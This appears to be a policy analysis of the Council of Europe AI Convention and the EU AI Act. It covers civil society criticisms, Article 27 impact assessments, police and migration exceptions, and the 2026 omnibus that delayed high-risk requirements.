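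ECNL responded on 6 June with *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* (2024), which it wrote as CINGO's representative without naming an author. ECNL called the treaty an "(empty) eggshell" and objected to the national security exemption, the "double standards" for the public and private sectors, and "vaguely worded commitments that turn rights into general principles". It also complained that the treaty's principles do not include protecting health and the environment.

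ECNL is right about the principles. Health and the environment appear in the preamble, which encourages states to consider wider risks but imposes no duty. The environment appears once more in Article 19, on public consultation. Neither would help someone who wanted to challenge a data centre's energy or water use.

When the treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024, Fanucci, commenting under their own name, told Reuters that governments had "watered down" the text into broad principles, as DW's *US, UK, EU sign international AI treaty* (2024) reported that day. Fanucci called the treaty's principles and obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that their legal certainty and enforceability were in doubt. Global Government Forum's *First global AI treaty signed by US, UK and EU governments* (2024) quotes the comments more fully, including Fanucci's description of the lighter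 scrutiny of companies as a "double standard" that was "disappointing".

Parts of the statement closely match ECNL's June text, including the claim that the treaty's language "raises serious questions" about legal certainty. Fanucci may have helped to write that text or drawn on it later. Either way, the two should not count as independent assessments. But the EDPS reached a similar conclusion separately, from within the EU's delegation.

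The treaty has many of the caveats that Fanucci describes. Under Article 15(2), a state need only "seek to ensure", "as appropriate for the context", that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Article 14 requires remedies only to the extent that a state's international obligations already do. Her description is less true of firmer duties such as Article 26, which requires every party to set up independent oversight with the necessary powers, expertise and resources.

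### The case for a broad treaty

The explanatory report says that the drafters deliberately chose "a high level of generality" so that the principles could apply flexibly as circumstances change. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the CAI, defended the wider strategy at a conference in June 2024. According to the automatic transcript in EuroDIG's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024), he acknowledged press criticism for being too inviting to non-European countries. But he thought that a treaty for Europe alone would miss many of the countries that matter most, because most AI systems come from outside the EU.

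David Fairchild, who led Canada's delegation, gave another reason at the same event. Treaties usually build on existing national laws, but most countries had no AI law. Fairchild saw the observer states' job as keeping the text open to as many countries as possible.

Supporters also hope that the treaty will become stricter over time. PACE expected the Conference of the Parties to "foster advances over time, through reporting requirements and peer pressure". The conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty and propose amendments. But under the treaty, an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so any one party can block it. A separate protocol, like the one on cloning, would be easier if it bound only the states that joined it. Parties can also change their declarations on companies at any time, and Article 3 does not prevent a state from moving from full application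 to the weaker option.

Hoxtell expects the treaty's flexibility to help it survive political and technological change, but thinks its treatment of companies and national security will probably limit its effect. In Hoxtell's view, the closed drafting weakened the treaty's democratic legitimacy, though an open and active Conference of the Parties could repair some of the damage. Hoxtell also considers it highly unlikely that the US will ratify under President Trump. If it doesn't, governments will have made their largest concession on companies to win over a country that may never be bound by the treaty. They did gain signatures from Canada and Japan, which had supported the US position.

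### Signatures and ratifications

The Convention had not entered into force as of late October 2026, the date of the latest available count. Twenty states and the EU had signed it, according to the Dutch database. The signatories include 15 of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, and the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Albania signed most recently, in June 2026.

Only the EU has ratified the Convention, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). It declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to companies through the AI Act and possibly other EU law. This is formally the stricter choice, but most of the Act's duties apply to high-risk systems. It is unclear whether that is enough to apply the Convention's principles to all the private systems they cover.

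The database lists declarations on companies from only the EU, Norway and Ukraine. The other signatories, including the US, the UK, Canada and Japan, can wait until they ratify to declare their choice, so the dispute that nearly stopped the negotiations is still unresolved for most of them.

The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three. If four more signatories, including three member states, ratified in December 2026, the Convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027. The first reports on how governments deal with companies would then be due by April 2029.

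## Impact assessments and police exceptions in the AI Act

The EU has said it will apply the Convention through the AI Act, so what people in the EU gain from either law depends largely on the Act's safeguards. Besides the national security exemption, Fanucci and ECNL have criticised in detail the Act's exceptions for police and migration authorities and the fundamental rights impact assessment that Article 27 requires of some deployers. The EU postponed that requirement in 2026, before it had taken effect.

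### How the assessment entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal did not require impact assessments. It required providers to manage the risks of high-risk systems but placed much lighter duties on deployers. This left a gap, because a provider can test a program's accuracy without knowing which neighbourhoods a city will use it in or what officials will do to the people it flags.

In 2022, ECNL proposed amendments to require deployers to carry out an impact assessment. *Packed with loopholes* (2024) says the campaign wanted the assessment to be mandatory for public authorities and companies, with published findings and a real say for the people affected. Jonathan Day and Eva Simon of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, Karolina Iwańska of ECNL and Kerttu Willamo of the European Civic Forum wrote the paper. Fanucci was not a co-author.

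The European Parliament took up much of this in June 2023. Its text required almost all deployers of high-risk systems to plan how they would reduce the harms they found. A deployer that could not produce such a plan had to refrain from using the system. Most deployers also had to involve representatives of the people affected and give bodies such as equality authorities six weeks to respond. The member states' position had no equivalent, and Article 27 is the compromise between the two.

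### What Article 27 requires

The duty to do an impact assessment applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any company that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants does not have to do one.

Before first using the system, the deployer must describe:

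- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and the specific harms they risk
- how staff will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that enforces the Act) and update the assessment if circumstances change. Public bodies must also enter a summary of the findings in a public EU database, but banks and insurers do not have to publish anything.

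### The criticisms in the 2024 enforcement report

Fanucci criticised Article 27's impact assessment in an August 2024 report, written with four ECNL colleagues for the European AI & Society Fund, which finances civil society groups. The report, *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues, 2024), calls the assessment an important preventative safeguard but its explicit requirements "relatively weak".

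Their main objection is that deployers must list possible impacts but have no clear duty to judge whether those impacts are acceptable, or to prevent them where possible. Deployers only have to say what they will do if a risk materialises. This is a fair reading of Article 27, which differs sharply from the Parliament's version. But other laws still apply. If a public body discovers unlawful discrimination, completing the assessment does not entitle it to go ahead, and the assessment could be used as evidence against it.

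The negotiators also moved the consultation of affected people and civil society into a recital, which is not binding, so deployers can choose whether to consult them. Police and migration authorities do not have to publish their findings, which go into a part of the database that the public cannot see.

The fourth criticism concerns Article 6, which sets out when a system counts as high-risk. A provider whose system falls within a listed use, such as hiring, can conclude that the system poses no significant risk because, for example, it only performs a preparatory task. The deployer then doesn't have to do an assessment either. Day and colleagues worry that a "preparatory" tool could still influence decisions about people, and that regulators may lack the money and staff to check every claim.

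Under Article 6, however, a system within a listed use always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate or predict things about them. This keeps many of the most worrying systems in the high-risk category. Providers that exempt themselves must also document their reasons and register the system, so Iwańska and colleagues exaggerate slightly when they write that such a provider would have no obligations under the Act.

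The August report's points about acceptability, consultation and publication appear in nearly the same words in *Packed with loopholes*, which was published four months earlier. Iwańska co-wrote both. The August report is good evidence that Fanucci agrees with these criticisms, but not that Fanucci originated them.

### A welfare system and a migration system

Iwańska and colleagues give the example of Company A, which develops a risk assessment system for welfare and sells it to several municipalities. Company A is the provider and each municipality is a deployer. If a municipality builds the system itself, or commissions one for its own use under its own name, it has the duties of both provider and deployer.

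Suppose the system scores people who claim benefits, and officials use the scores to help decide who is eligible. Company A cannot classify the system as not high-risk, because it profiles claimants. The company must manage the system's risks, document how it works and register it.

A municipality buys the system, does its assessment and finds that the scores flag lone parents more often than other claimants. It must record this risk, explain how officials will check the scores and set out how claimants can complain. Article 27 does not require the municipality to decide whether the higher rate is acceptable, but it must notify the regulator, publish a summary and tell claimants that it uses the system. A local advice group could find the entry in the database, see who made the system and ask the municipality to justify it.

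If a migration authority buys a similar system to score visa applicants, it must still do the assessment and notify the regulator, but only the Commission and national authorities can read its database entry. According to Iwańska and colleagues, that entry leaves out the instructions for use and any description of the system's logic, and the authority need not register real-world tests. An applicant's lawyer may therefore not know that the system exists. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, but EU or national law can restrict it, and someone who doesn't know about a system is unlikely to ask for an explanation. The lawyer would have to rely on freedom of information requests, procurement records or journalists to learn about the system.

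### Exceptions to the bans

The police exceptions matter most where the Act otherwise bans a practice outright.

| Practice | What the Act bans | What it leaves open to police or migration authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Live biometric identification | Police use in public places | Use for three listed purposes, under conditions |
| Emotion recognition | Use at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Use in policing and migration |
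| Predictive policing | Predicting that someone will offend solely from a profile or personality traits | Predicting where crime will occur, and supporting an officer's assessment of a suspect |
| Biometric categorisation | Inferring traits such as race or sexuality from biometric data | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data |

Live biometric identification picks people out as they pass, usually by comparing their faces with a database. The AI Act bans police from using it except to search for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. The country must first pass a law allowing these uses. Police must then complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. The ban does not cover searches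 of recorded footage.

Article 5 lets police postpone the approval and the registration in urgent cases, but not the assessment. The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the amended text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Iwańska and colleagues are wrong that police can delay the assessment as well as the approval in an emergency, and Day and colleagues are wrong that police could skip the assessment.

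The Act allows predictive policing software to support an officer's assessment only if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Both ECNL texts omit this condition. Their point about places is stronger, because the Act's ban does not cover a program that sends patrols to a district because earlier patrols recorded many offences there. Residents may then face more stops even though the program has profiled none of them.

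The gap in the ban on emotion recognition is harder to defend. If the science is too doubtful for schools and offices, it is also too doubtful for borders, where a mistake could lead to someone being refused asylum. Day and colleagues add that the Act does not ban any uses of AI specific to migration, and that AI in the EU's large migration databases does not have to comply before 2030.

### The governments' reasons and civil society's gains

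Governments defended the exceptions by arguing that police need AI to tackle serious crime and cannot disclose everything about how they use it. When the member states and Parliament reached their deal in December 2023, the Council of the EU said the changes for law enforcement preserved the police's ability to use AI and respected the confidentiality of sensitive operational data. Under Recital 33 of the Act, live identification is justified only where it is strictly necessary for a public interest that outweighs the risks.

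These are good reasons for letting police look for a kidnapped child and for keeping a current investigation secret, but weaker reasons for hiding that an authority owns a system. A public entry could name the system and summarise its risks without revealing whom the police are looking for.

Day and colleagues fear that governments will use the exceptions to legitimise facial recognition that data protection authorities had stopped, including at protests. But the Act does not oblige any country to allow live identification, and each can pass stricter rules or a full ban.

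Civil society also made substantial gains. Iwańska and colleagues call the list of bans "a major win" and credit campaigners with securing the right to complain to a regulator, the right to an explanation and the possibility of collective action by consumers. Day and colleagues say they persuaded the EU institutions to adopt the impact assessment. Campaigners are judging their own success, but the original proposal did not include these rights, which supports their claims.

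The new rights have limits. A regulator must take a complaint into account but does not have to issue a decision on it. Collective action protects people only as consumers, so an organisation could act for borrowers whom a bank's system scored unfairly, but not for protesters whom police identified by their faces.

### Guidelines and the assessment template

Much of the Act is vague, so guidance on how to apply it matters a great deal. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the original bans took effect in February 2025, and the Commission has published guidelines on them. Guidance on high-risk systems took longer. In its November 2025 omnibus proposal (copy published by the Council of the EU), the Commission still listed guidelines on high-risk classification and an impact assessment template as in preparation.

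The template could correct some of Article 27's weaknesses by including questions about whom deployers consulted and why they consider the remaining risks acceptable, but it cannot create new legal duties. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, asked the Commission to consult the network's members and others while drafting the template. The Commission has since invited comments on a draft (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

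Fanucci and their co-authors had recommended that civil society prepare its own template by early 2025. ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published one, *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, in December 2025. It sets out a five-phase process and a questionnaire, mainly for public authorities. ECNL says an assessment "must inform deployment decisions, not merely justify them after the fact". The guide therefore includes a step missing from Article 27, but authorities do not have to follow it.

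### The digital omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025. Parliament adopted the final text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The omnibus entered into force on 27 July.

Its main effect is to delay the requirements for high-risk uses such as welfare, hiring and policing, including Article 27, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date moves from August 2027 to August 2028. Police who want to use live identification probably cannot wait until December 2027 to do an assessment, because Article 5, which already applies, requires one before use.

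The European Union justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Regulators presume that a provider who follows the standards complies with the Act. Without them, a company might pay for a solution that a regulator later rejects. Euronews (2025) reported that the bodies that must check some systems also cannot start work until countries set up the necessary structures.

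This is a reasonable case for giving providers more time, but it is less convincing for the impact assessment, which relies more on the deployer's knowledge of its own work than on technical standards. A municipality needs information from the provider, but it could start listing the people its system affects without waiting for an engineering standard.

Nine organisations, including ECNL, opposed the package in *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper coordinated by European Digital Rights (EDRi). They argue that the Commission should have supplied guidance and resources instead of reopening the law. They also warn that providers will rush systems to market before the new date, because systems already on sale may escape the full requirements unless their makers substantially modify them.

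This concern is serious under the final regulation. If Company A sells the first copy of its welfare system in November 2027, it can keep selling copies without meeting the new requirements as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems for public authorities have a final deadline, so a municipality that buys a copy in 2029 would have until 2 August 2030 to comply. There is no such deadline for an unchanged credit-scoring system at a private bank.

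The omnibus affects several other safeguards:

- **Self-classification.** The Commission wanted to stop requiring providers who exempt their own systems to register them. The final text keeps the requirement, but the public entry no longer gives the reasons or the countries where the system is available. Regulators can still request the provider's assessment.
- **Impact assessments.** Deployers may refer to or copy relevant parts of their data protection impact assessment. The joint paper warns that some will treat this as a substitute, though the text still requires both.
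- **Access to documents.** Bodies that protect fundamental rights must request documents under the Act through the market surveillance authority. They keep any direct powers they have under other laws.
- **Staff training.** Providers and deployers must support staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they know enough. This could weaken human oversight, because an untrained official is less likely to question a score.

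The omnibus did not change the police exceptions. It amended the bans only by adding AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

ECNL's verdict is a little milder than the coalition's. In *AI Omnibus* (2026), ECNL calls the result harmful deregulation but says that many of the worst proposals failed, and it welcomes the survival of the impact assessment. It even notes that its own guide recommended cross-references to data protection assessments. Neither text names Fanucci, so these are the views of ECNL and its coalition.

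Both texts also object that the Commission consulted mainly companies when preparing the package, made no proper assessment of its effects on rights and did not use the Advisory Forum, a body for outside experts that the Act provides for. Francine Cunningham, regulatory and public affairs director at the law firm Bird & Bird, similarly told Euronews that the omnibus process bypassed the usual impact assessments and consultations. The Forum did not yet exist when ECNL wrote in May 2026, but it held its second meeting on 16 November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

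Others thought the changes too small. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry found the EU's wider deregulation too slow, while digital rights groups said it went too far. Raposo is right that most of the high-risk duties survive on paper, but they do little to help someone whom a welfare system wrongly flags before those duties apply.

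ECNL considers the Data Omnibus the greater threat. This separate proposal to amend EU data protection law was still under negotiation in May 2026. It would narrow the definition of personal data, and the AI Act relies on that definition when it refers to profiling. If Company A could claim that it cannot identify the claimants in its data, it might argue that its system does not profile anyone and try to classify it as not high-risk.
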